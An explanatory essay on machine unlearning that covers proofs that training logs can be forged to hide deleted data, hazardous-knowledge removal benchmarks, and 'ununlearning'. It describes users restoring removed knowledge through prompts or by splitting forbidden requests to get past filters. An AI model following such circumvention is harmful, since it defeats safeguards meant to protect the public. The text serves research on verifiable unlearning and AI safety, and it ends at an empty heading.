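# Anvith Thudi's auditability argument and the removal of hazardous knowledge from AI models

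## Two aims of unlearning: deleting data and removing dangerous knowledge

Anvith Thudi is a PhD student in machine learning at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, where he belongs to Nicolas Papernot's research group. He works, among other things, on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain data or knowledge. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, proved that neither a finished model nor the record of its training can show that the developer left particular data out. (They presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2022.)

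The proof bears on the wider question of how anyone could know that a model has lost information. Anyone with access to a database can confirm that a record was deleted by searching for it. A model has no comparable records to search. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which Papernot co-wrote, points out that nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information inside a trained model and delete it. This is because of how training works.

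### How a model takes in its data

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The 2022 proof is about classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and assign it one of a fixed set of labels.

Training starts from random parameters. The training program picks a small group of examples, a minibatch (32 is a common size), and measures the model's error on each with a formula called the loss. For each example it then computes a gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each parameter went up a little. It averages these gradients over the minibatch and moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the average loss:

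new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

Here g₁ to g_b are the gradients of the b examples in the minibatch, and η, the learning rate, is a small constant that sets the step length. The program repeats this update, usually going through the whole dataset several times, until the loss has nearly stopped falling.

The examples in a minibatch affect the parameters only through their average. Forging, the technique central to the 2022 proof, uses this to match a recorded step with different data. Each step also starts from where the previous one ended, so an example from early in training has some influence on every later step. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote that chance also plays a large part, since the program draws minibatches at random and two runs on the same data will usually end with different parameters. They also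 noted that two models trained on different data may have the same parameters.

A developer can keep a training log by saving the model's state (all its parameters at that moment) at intervals and recording the data and settings used at each step. An outside checker can then start from one saved state, repeat the recorded steps on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved state. The two rarely match exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the checker accepts any difference below a small threshold. According to his page on cleverhans, the website of Papernot's group, Thudi co-authored *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which introduced these logs. Their original purpose was to let a model's owner show that they had trained it, in case someone else stole it.

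### Deleting a person's data

Cao and Yang named the field in their 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Earlier work on removing single examples from one type of classifier was called "decremental learning". Cao and Yang had several uses in mind, including repairing a malware detector after attackers slip bad examples into its training data. Bad entries can also get in by accident. One of their lab members lent a laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the lab member kept getting news about the show even after deleting the search.

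In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a privacy right known as the "right to be forgotten", and Cao and Yang report that Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling by October of that year. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, has since given people a broad right to make companies erase their personal data. Machine learning researchers often read this right as covering trained models too, although Bogen and colleagues stress that this is still disputed. The concern is that neural networks memorise some of their training data, so a company that deletes a customer's file may still hold part of its contents in a model.

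Cao and Yang proposed rewriting a learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a few sums. To remove an example, the operator subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. The method does not work for neural networks, because each training step depends on all the earlier ones and a few sums cannot capture the result.

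The remaining option for a neural network is to discard the model and train a new one without the data. This is the simplest form of exact unlearning, which means retraining all or part of a model without the data it should lose. Because training involves chance, Bourtoule and colleagues defined success strictly in terms of the distribution of models that training could produce. Training on an example and then unlearning it must give the same distribution as never training on it. Differential privacy does not meet this standard, because it keeps each person's influence on a model small but not zero.

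Their method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training), reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and classifies new inputs by a vote among the 20 models. The developer also cuts each shard into, say, 50 slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the model's state before each new slice. If a customer whose data is in slice 30 of shard 7 asks for deletion, the developer removes the data, restores shard 7's model to its state before slice 30, and retrains it from there, leaving the other 19 models unchanged.

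With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the speed-up was only 1.36 times, and the share of images whose true label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points. Developers also cannot apply SISA to a model that has already gone through ordinary training. Bourtoule and colleagues assumed that the company was honest, but Thudi and colleagues later dropped that assumption.

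Approximate unlearning avoids most of the computation of retraining by editing the trained model's parameters to come close to what retraining would have given. In one method, amnesiac machine learning, the developer records how much each batch of data changes the parameters during training, and later subtracts the changes that came from the unwanted data. This is fast, but it doesn't undo the unwanted data's effect on later training steps, which started from parameters that the data had already shifted. Researchers usually judge approximate methods by how close the edited parameters are to those of a retrained model, or by whether an attacker can still tell that the data was in the training set.

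Thudi and colleagues compare unlearning to returning one friend's bricks from a Lego castle built with bricks from several friends. The builder can take the whole castle apart (retraining), rebuild only one wall if each friend's bricks were kept to a single wall (SISA), or try to pull the bricks out with a special tool while the castle stands (approximate unlearning).

### Removing dangerous knowledge

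A classifier chooses from the same list of labels even after unlearning some of its training data, but a large language model can write almost anything. As these models spread, developers began to look to unlearning to control what a model could produce. One concern was hazardous knowledge, meaning information in a model that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons.

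Researchers needed a public way to measure whether hazardous knowledge had been removed from a model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provided one, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Publishing questions on how to make a weapon would itself help people make one, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about precursors to the hazardous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. In biology, for example, they covered published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, which they regard as a precursor to developing new viruses.

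Some evidence supports the proxy. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on them. Both models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, before and after the removal of hazardous knowledge. That supports the benchmark as a measure of biological knowledge, at least for two models of 2024, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model could help someone make weapons. Li and colleagues hold that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but they do not infer that a high-scoring one is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps.

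Li and colleagues also published a removal method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), whose set-up most later methods share. The developer assembles a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. For biology, Li's team used research papers as the forget set and ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set. RMU then adjusts the parameters to disrupt the model's internal activity on the forget set while keeping it close to the original on the retain set. The team kept the WMDP questions out of the forget set because they wanted RMU to remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited number of samples.

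The meaning of "forget set" had changed. When a customer asks for erasure, the forget set is the data to be deleted, but Li and colleagues used the term for a sample that represented a much larger body of hazardous knowledge.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, which introduced the removal method K-FADE, write the two aims as different mathematical problems. Sometimes the developer knows which training data is responsible. The target is then the model that would have come from training on everything else, and the problem is to find parameters θ close to that model's parameters:

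θ ≈ parameters after training on (all data − forget set)

Where the developer does not know, the problem is to find the θ that maximises

L(θ) − γ × KL(original outputs, new outputs)

L(θ) goes up as the content of the forget set becomes less likely to appear in the model's output. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities on the retain set have moved from the original ones, and γ sets the penalty for moving them. This is output suppression, which makes a model unlikely to produce certain content, whatever data taught it that content. The formula doesn't compare the model with one that never trained on the forget set, and the forget set only needs to contain samples of the unwanted output. Bogen and colleagues doubt that suppression counts as unlearning and think it looks more like alignment, the training that steers a model towards acceptable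 behaviour.

A customer who asks for erasure can identify the data, and the company has to remove it even if the model gets worse. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability also wants the model to stay useful, and so faces a trade-off from the start. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe the developer's aim as a model that cannot perform some task X, such as developing a bioweapon, regardless of which training data made X possible. Often nobody knows which data that was. A model's grasp of chemistry presumably comes from a vast number of textbooks, articles and forum posts, nearly all of them harmless. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the developer can identify the data points in that case.

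### Three claims about a model

A developer who announces that a model has "unlearned" something could mean any of the following:

1. The developer did not train the model on the data.
2. The knowledge is not in the model's parameters.
3. The model cannot do the harmful task.

A person who asks for erasure needs the claim about training data, which concerns how the model was trained. That claim can be true even if the model has the knowledge. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer retrains a model without any document containing a particular phone number, but the model may still produce the number from patterns in other phone numbers. The knowledge can also be missing from a model that was trained on the data, because a lot of training text leaves no recoverable trace.

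A model's knowledge also does not fully determine its abilities. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score on WMDP may know every component of a weapon and still be unable to put them together. A user may also enable a model without the knowledge to do the task by supplying the missing facts in the prompt, which Shumailov and colleagues call ununlearning.

Most tests of removal in language models measure only the model's answers. A low WMDP score does not show which data the developer used. It is also only indirect evidence about the parameters, because they can encode an answer that the model does not output.

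## The 2022 proof that a model cannot show which data it forgot

A company that claims to have removed a customer's data from a model could offer an auditor the model's parameters and training log as evidence. Thudi and colleagues argue that a dishonest company could produce both without having removed anything, because different data can lead to the same training update.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 1.0, and trains on minibatches of two examples. The examples in one minibatch have gradients 2 and 4, and those in another have gradients 1 and 5. Both pairs average 3, so with a learning rate of 0.1 either minibatch moves the parameter to 0.7. If the customer's record is the example with gradient 4, a log that lists the other minibatch will still pass a check, because anyone who repeats the step will also get 0.7.

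### Valid logs and forged logs

Thudi and colleagues treat a log as a sequence of pairs (wᵢ, xᵢ), where wᵢ is the model's parameters before step i and xᵢ is the minibatch for that step. If g is the update rule, the log is valid with tolerance ε when every step satisfies

distance(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

How large the tolerance should be is a question they leave open.

Let D be the original dataset and D′ a dataset without the customer's record. A forging map takes any log that is exactly valid for D, keeps all the saved states, and replaces the minibatches with ones from D′ so that the new log is valid with tolerance ε. If such a map exists, D′ "forges" D.

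The final parameters are the same in both logs, so training without the record could have produced them. The original model therefore already meets the definition of approximate unlearning, even though it was trained on the record, and the company could satisfy that definition by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues fault other works for comparing parameters in this way, as well as an earlier paper of Thudi's own.

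The stricter definition from Bourtoule and colleagues compares the whole distribution of models that training could produce. The 2022 paper argues that a company could make these distributions match too, by choosing how often to sample each minibatch from D′. This works only if the company controls the sampling, so a definition that fixed the sampling rule would prevent it, but such a definition would already specify a procedure.

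The company still either trained on the record or did not, and a forged log gives a false account of what it did. When the paper calls unlearning "not well-defined", it conflates the claim that the parameters don't determine what happened with the claim that there is no fact about what happened. Its conclusions about auditing need only the first claim, applied to logs as well as parameters.

### Why proof-of-learning fails as proof of unlearning

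The logs in *Proof-of-Learning* protect against model theft because a thief who has only the final model would have to invent a plausible sequence of states that ends at the stolen parameters. Small errors build up over thousands of steps, so such a sequence is hard to invent without doing the training.

A company that pretends to have retrained has a much easier task, because it already has a genuine sequence of states and only has to change the entries for the steps that used the customer's record. Thudi and colleagues introduced "proof-of-unlearning", a log offered as evidence of retraining, as a strawman to make this point. They stressed that they were not attacking proof-of-learning as a defence against theft.

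Thudi co-authored such an attack soon afterwards. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) concluded that nobody can develop a provably robust way to verify these logs without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness to false proofs as unsolved.

### How likely is a forgery?

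Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the probability that one dataset forges another. It assumes that D and D′ are independent samples from the same distribution, arranged in minibatches of b examples. Averaging over more examples brings the update closer to the distribution's mean update. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a minibatch's update is more than ε from that mean is at most σ²/(bε²). Two updates that are each within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so one minibatch can stand in for the other at that tolerance. The probability that D′ forges D with tolerance 2ε is therefore at least

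((1 − σ²/(bε²))(1 − (σ²/(bε²))ⁿ))^(mα)

The symbols are:

- b, the number of examples in a minibatch;
- ε, half the tolerance of the forged log;
- σ², the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all parameters and taken at whichever state in the logs makes it largest;
- n, the number of minibatches in D′;
- m, the greatest number of steps in a log;
- α, the number of different logs that training on D could produce from the same starting parameters.

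The factor 1 − σ²/(bε²) accounts for the probability that the original minibatch is close to the mean, and 1 − (σ²/(bε²))ⁿ for the probability that at least one of the n possible substitutes is close to it. The exponent is needed because a forging map has to work at every step of every log.

Take σ² = 1, ε = 0.1, m = 100 and α = 1, with n large enough that the factor for the substitutes is practically 1. With b = 10,000, σ²/(bε²) is 0.01 and the bound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With b = 1,000,000, the bound is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99.

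But α is rarely close to 1. The definition puts no restriction on the order of the data, so a dataset of only ten minibatches allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 steps. Even α = 1,000 brings the bound at b = 1,000,000 down to about 0.00005, and real minibatches are far smaller than a million examples. A cheating company would need to forge only the log of its own training run, so α would be 1, but with a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁶ and the same σ², the bound is uninformative until a minibatch has more than a trillion examples. Forgery could still be likely, since a lower bound near zero is compatible with any probability, but Theorem 2 is mostly informative about the limit of very large minibatches, where the probability tends to 1.

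Theorem 3 uses that limit. It supposes that an adversary can choose b and can keep drawing new examples from the distribution indefinitely, and that any particular example has zero probability of being drawn. Then for every ε > 0 and almost every dataset D, there is a larger finite dataset containing D that can be forged by a finite dataset with no examples in common with it. ("Almost every" leaves out only a set of datasets with total probability zero.)

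It follows (Corollary 2) that for minibatch gradient descent, unlearning is not well-defined over logs, and therefore not over models either. For any nonzero tolerance the checker picks, some dataset has a forgery that passes. The definition is meant to cover all finite datasets, so one counterexample is enough to defeat it. Thudi and colleagues rule out a tolerance of exactly zero because of rounding.

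These are existence results, and the paper acknowledges that it does not show what the forgeable datasets look like. The assumptions also favor the forger. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can sample indefinitely and that there are only finitely many digital images of a given size.

### The experiment

To test whether forging was possible in practice, Thudi and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They took training steps that had used a particular image and looked for minibatches without that image that gave nearly the same update. In 100 trials with minibatches of 1,000, across different images and stages of training, the new parameters differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. (Elsewhere the paper gives about 10⁻⁵ for large minibatches.)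 The error fell steeply as the minibatch size rose to 1,000 and more slowly after that, which fits the theory.

They then limited the substitutes to 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training set, and the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. If that is within the checker's tolerance, a company could claim it never used most of its data.

The experiment forged only single steps, not a complete log. An image normally appears once in every pass through the data, so forging a complete log would require succeeding in every pass. The authors call the results initial and left language models to later work.

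### Auditing the procedure instead

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company's only auditable claim is that it "used a particular algorithm designed to allow for external scrutiny". They compare this to differential privacy, which is a guarantee about the algorithm that analyses a dataset and which nobody can establish by looking at the output. An unlearning claim therefore needs an algorithm that removes the data's influence and evidence that the company ran it correctly. Retraining without the data meets the first requirement, but the company still has to provide evidence that it retrained.

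Thudi and his coauthors suggest verifiable computation, which covers techniques for proving that a particular calculation was run on particular inputs. They concede that this isn't enough, because a company could truthfully prove that it ran a training step on the substitute minibatch. An auditor would also need some control over where the data came from. Banning edits to logs wouldn't help much either, because the company could create a new log. The researchers accept that a checker who can defeat all known forgeries may be good enough in practice, but they expect an arms race between forgers and checkers.

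The paper leaves open whether "training without the data" is the right definition. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues argue in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that perfect retraining can expose other people's data, which is a separate reason to doubt the definition. If a company publishes the median of an odd number of entries and someone above the median withdraws, the recomputed median may reveal another person's entry. An audit of the retraining would find nothing wrong.

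### Is forging possible under strict checking?

The main objection to the 2022 paper is that its forgeries are only approximate. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) ask whether different data can produce exactly the same update. They found conditions that make this provably impossible and that can be checked quickly on a saved state. The conditions held at every state they sampled, including some that the earlier methodology had classed as forgeable. They attribute the disagreement to details that the definitions leave unspecified, and report that small errors grow during training until the final models are visibly different. Baluta has presented the test as a way to settle lawsuits over whether a company trained on copyrighted work.

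Exact forging is harder in a real network than in the toy example at the start of this section. The toy example had one parameter to match, while the version of LeNet that Suliman and colleagues tested has 61,706, which must all match at once. For fully connected networks, they proved that two different single examples with ordinary labels never give the same gradient. Larger minibatches with identical gradients can exist, but the known ones contain impossible pixel values. The researchers conjecture that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible.

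But even an honest company may be unable to reproduce its training steps exactly. Suliman and colleagues got zero error when they repeated training steps on the same hardware and software with the relevant optimisations turned off. With the same settings on a different type of graphics processor, the error was about 10⁻⁶. They therefore suggest a tolerance no larger than the error that honest recomputation produces.

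The known forgeries do badly by that standard. When LeNet was trained on MNIST with ordinary settings and minibatches of 1,000, honest recomputation gave errors of about 10⁻⁸ on the same processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different one. Thudi's team reported a forging error of 10⁻⁶ for a very similar set-up, which is ten to a hundred times larger. When Suliman's team replaced whole minibatches, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at standard precision. It was 100 times as large at bfloat16, a lower-precision number format.

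Replacing one example in a large minibatch is easier, since the other examples stay the same. At low precision, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the honest error. But it varied a lot during training, and a forger has to succeed at every step that used the example.

The checker still has to choose a threshold. A threshold of 10⁻⁸, chosen after testing on the checker's own processor, could reject a genuine log from another machine, but raising it to 10⁻⁶ to avoid this could let some forgeries through. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, work on reducing these differences between machines, which would allow a stricter threshold.

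A forger might instead construct artificial data to match the update more closely. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved under mild assumptions that the volume of data points that match the update to within a tolerance ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2). Here d is the number of values that describe a data point, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the gradient. If d − r were 20, a tolerance ten times smaller would make this bound ten billion times smaller. They infer that a forger would need very unusual data, which an auditor might spot with statistical tests.

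These objections seriously weaken the claim that a log can never be good evidence, because no known forgery works reliably against a careful checker with the full log, the data and suitable hardware. They weaken the claim about models much less, because someone who has only the finished parameters has no steps to repeat. A checker who recomputes the whole log is also auditing how the company carried out a procedure, which is close to what Thudi's team recommended. However, Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that repeating every step may be impossible for large language models trained on web-scale data.

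### Methods that an outsider could check

In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, including Papernot, took up the proposal to audit the procedure. In their protocol, the company and its users agree on the training and unlearning algorithms in advance. The company proves cryptographically that it trained the model on a particular dataset using the agreed algorithm. When a user asks for deletion, the company proves that it ran the unlearning algorithm and that the user's record is no longer in the dataset. Later updates need proofs too, so the company can't quietly put the record back.

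The proofs are SNARKs, short certificates that let a user check that a computation was done correctly without repeating it. Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented the protocol for linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks. Once training had been verified, verifying the unlearning added little overhead.

The guarantee depends on the agreed algorithm. For example, the protocol also works with amnesiac machine learning, but that method leaves the data's indirect influence behind even if the company proves it ran the method correctly. The company could also add the same data again under a fake user's name. Eisenhofer and colleagues put this outside the scope of their work, so their protocol does not settle where data comes from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) addresses forging more directly by formally defining a forgery in its security analysis.

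Proofs of this kind are demanding, and much of the field still relies on easier checks. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed with image classifiers that a provider can pass output checks almost every time without changing the model's internal representations. They propose comparing those representations before and after unlearning, which can reveal whether the provider changed them. By the 2022 argument, though, the comparison can't establish which data the provider used.

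*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) uses "auditability" in a weaker sense. The provider calculates a statistic that measures how clearly the change in a language model's output probabilities separates the deleted data from the rest. The method can train the model to increase this separation. It then generates answers with the original model and rejects those that the statistic flags. A provider could score well while still running a model that had trained on the deleted data, so a good score does not make the deletion auditable in Thudi's sense.

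Another approach is to keep the data out of the parameters. Developers usually pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2025) replace fine-tuning with in-context learning, in which the developer puts a few examples of the task in the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged. To unlearn an example, the developer reselects the prompt's examples as if the deleted one had never been available.

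If the developer picked the examples at random, this means replacing at most one of them. Better selection methods group similar examples into clusters and take one from the middle of each, so a deletion could move the cluster centres and change the whole selection. The 2024 version of the work, *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, describes a method called ERASE that rounds the positions of the centres so that a single deletion rarely moves them. The average amount of computation needed for unlearning then doesn't depend on the size of the model or the dataset.

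The disadvantage is that every query has a longer prompt and takes more computation. On a task about understanding sports, ERASE with two examples took less computation than fine-tuning only if the model received fewer than about 5,200 queries per deletion request.

The papers argue that the method saves computation, but it would also help an auditor, who could read the prompt and check whether it contains the deleted example. The auditor would still have to check how the developer selected the other examples, because the deleted one could have affected that choice.

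The developer can exactly unlearn the examples used to adapt the model, but this leaves anything the model learned in pretraining in its parameters. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) aims to delete data exactly from the parameters of billion-parameter language models by replaying their training deterministically, which requires the developer to have kept the records needed for the replay.

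## Does the proof carry over from data to dangerous knowledge?

The 2022 proof is about training data, and it doesn't establish what a model can or can't do. Even if nobody can show that a model did not train on a set of virology papers, it doesn't follow that nobody can guarantee it has lost the ability to help make a virus, though that may be true. Thudi and colleagues wrote about people's right to have their data deleted and did not discuss dangerous capabilities.

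### Why forging a log does not hide a capability

A model's abilities depend on its parameters, the prompt and any tools it has. Training affects those abilities only through the parameters, so two models with the same parameters have the same abilities, even if they were trained differently.

Suppose a model answers 65% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and its developer forges a log that lists no virology papers. The model will still answer 65% correctly, because the developer changed only the log. An examiner who knows nothing about the training can run the test and find the knowledge.

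So the proof limits what anyone can claim about data, but it doesn't affect measurements of behaviour. If a model keeps giving correct answers that it could hardly have guessed, it has the knowledge. Wrong answers are weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge, because a different prompt might have produced the right ones and nobody can try every prompt. This makes it hard to guarantee that a capability is gone, and making logs impossible to forge wouldn't make it any easier.

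### Forging away a whole subject

The 2022 theorems also support weaker conclusions about whole subjects than about single records. Theorems 2 and 3 assume that the substitute examples come from the same distribution as the originals. If the original data included virology papers, a large substitute dataset would probably include different virology papers, so the forged log would hide particular documents but not the subject.

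To hide the subject, the forger would have to draw on data without any virology, which has a different average update. Let p be the share of virology in the original data, μᵥ the average update from a virology example and μᵣ the average update from everything else. The average over all the original data is then (1 − p)μᵣ + pμᵥ, which differs from the average without virology by

p(μᵥ − μᵣ)

If p is 0.001 and the distance between μᵥ and μᵣ is 1, the gap is 0.001, or a thousand times a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Larger minibatches made forgery easier in the 2022 theorems because both datasets had the same average. Here the averages differ, so larger minibatches would bring randomly chosen substitutes closer to the wrong one.

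This doesn't rule out forgery, since a forger can choose substitutes deliberately. Thudi and colleagues also prove that a dataset with a close enough match for every possible update could be used to forge any other dataset, though they expect such a dataset to be hard to build. But their main theorems don't show that a developer could hide having trained on an entire field.

### What does carry over

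A developer might compare an edited model with one it trained without hazardous data and find the two nearly identical. By the 2022 argument, this proves nothing about how the developer made the edited model, because there is no "universally verifiable unlearning property of the weights" (the model's parameters). That is a serious problem for a customer who asked for erasure. It matters much less to someone worried about misuse, because a model with the same weights as one that never saw the data also has the same abilities. The harder problem for that person is that "nearly identical" usually means similar on some set of tests, and the models may still differ on other prompts.

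A model can also learn similar things from different data, so proving that data was deleted does not prove that a capability is absent. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but the model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs of the character.

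The 2022 paper comes closest to discussing capabilities in a passage on data attribution, or tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Thudi and colleagues argue that attribution is ill-defined wherever forging is possible. For instance, nobody could blame a model's unfairness on its data alone without also constraining how the developer trained it. A developer looking for the documents behind a dangerous ability would face the same objection.

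But the documents the developer actually used still had an effect, and the developer could look for it by retraining without them and checking whether the ability disappears.

That test is not conclusive either. In discussing copyright, Bogen and colleagues consider a company that retrains a model without an artist's work and gets similar pictures anyway. They argue that this wouldn't clear the company, because copies or imitations of the work may remain in the data and chance affects every training run.

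### Ununlearning

Shumailov and Papernot, who co-wrote the 2022 proof, published *UnUnlearning* with colleagues in June 2024. The paper makes a separate argument that bears directly on dangerous knowledge. It assumes that the developer is honest and has removed the knowledge perfectly, and that the adversary is now the user, who tries to put it back.

They set privacy aside and discuss only the removal of forbidden knowledge, which they call unlearning for content regulation. They define knowledge to include the text of the prompt and any documents the model can retrieve, as well as what is in the parameters. Unlearning changes only the parameters.

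The main example divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which combine them. The axioms are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, and a cat that is big and striped is a tiger. Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose the developer forbids any reasoning about tigers and removes the concept completely. The model still has the concepts "big" and "striped", which it needs for reasoning about zebras, and the concept "cat". A user can write that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat and then ask about tigers as before. The developer could prevent this by also removing "striped", but then the model would get worse at reasoning about zebras.

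Shumailov and colleagues write the general claim as

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, and X̂ is the forbidden material. With a suitable prompt, the unlearned model gives about the same output as the original.

The same could happen with weapons. A developer might remove every text that uses the word "bomb", so that the model can no longer define the word. A user could then describe a substance with the relevant properties under another name, and a model that retained enough chemistry might derive a way to make it.

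Better unlearning would not help, because the argument already assumes the ideal result under the usual definition, which is a model that never trained on the forbidden data. If a user can restore the knowledge in that model, no approximate method can be expected to do better.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which blocks certain queries and responses while people use the model. They expect filters to be imperfect too, partly because context can determine whether a query is harmful. Developers could also explicitly teach the model that some subjects are off limits, but they would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a user could get around the ban by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. A malicious user may even learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

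The ununlearning paper uses the tiger and the bomb to illustrate how ununlearning could work, but it reports no experiments and so doesn't measure how often this happens. It also doesn't rely on the 2022 proof. It cites the 2022 paper once, in a list of works on inexact (approximate) unlearning. That placement is odd because the 2022 paper rejects the usual definition of approximate unlearning.

### Can removal still make misuse harder?

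The equation doesn't limit how long the prompt is or how hard it is to write. One line is enough to define a tiger, but describing a weapon might require many precise details, and a novice may not know which ones are missing. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't perfectly solve some tasks from a description alone. If the prompt has to contain most of a specialist textbook, the user must first find the textbook and know which parts matter.

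Removal could therefore make misuse harder even if it can't prevent it. It would hinder people who know little the most and experts the least, since experts can supply the missing facts, though they also need the model less. *UnUnlearning* claims in its title only that unlearning is "not sufficient", which is compatible with this reply.

How much the downside grows depends on how much information the user has to supply. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks the model to explain the difficult parts. Another user might lack only one fact that is innocuous by itself, such as the details of a single reaction. A model with a search tool might find missing details without the user's help, and a model that reasons well needs fewer of them.

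Barez and colleagues worry that a model could rebuild a capability even when the user supplies nothing, for example by working out a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They think removal gets harder as the target moves from particular training examples to general knowledge spread over many documents, then to knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and finally to capabilities that combine several skills.

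They also point out that removing dangerous knowledge can make a model less safe. A model that no longer understands a type of software vulnerability may write code that contains it, and security professionals need that knowledge for their work. They suggest that researchers use unlearning for data removal where it works and develop other approaches for controlling capabilities.

Their paper is a review, and some of its warnings go beyond the evidence it presents. For instance, it suggests that a model that has unlearned one route to a chemical weapon may develop others that are harder to detect, but it gives no measurements. The general point about recombination is more secure, since language models are useful largely because they can combine what they know in new ways.

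### Removal and suppression in policy

Policymakers had meanwhile begun to treat unlearning as a safety measure. In a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Bogen, Shumailov and colleagues quote the statement in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including ones useful for making biological weapons. They argue that such statements conflate removing the influence of training data with suppressing outputs.

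Neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other. Harm also depends on how people use an output, which no change to the model can fully control.

For dangerous knowledge, the developer first has to decide what to remove. Bogen and colleagues accept that some material is hazardous enough to leave out, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course, and removing all of high school chemistry would be excessive. The forget set has to be broad enough to remove the capability without making the model much less useful.

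Suppression has a related difficulty, because a filter can block only subjects it can recognise. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge from the main model may therefore have to keep some of it in the filter. Filters also don't protect open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model without a filter.

Bogen and colleagues draw several lessons for policy:

- Regulators should decide whether they want removal or suppression. In many cases they probably care most about outputs.
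- Researchers should test a method against the particular law or risk it is meant to address, since success in privacy says little about copyright or weapons.
- Evaluations should cover the whole system, including its filters.
- Courts and regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, and not expect perfect results.

They also warn against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". In 2002, the computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar point about computers, calling the idea of a machine that runs every program except the harmful ones the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". A device as simple as a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but only because it can do very little at all.

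The advice to judge a developer's efforts resembles the 2022 recommendation to audit the procedure, but the reasons differ. Thudi's team wanted audits because no one can tell from the finished model which data the developer used. Bogen's team wants regulators to look at the developer's efforts because even a good procedure can't guarantee what a model will produce. An audit could confirm that a developer ran a removal method correctly, but someone would still have to test whether the method worked.

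### How later work uses the 2022 proof

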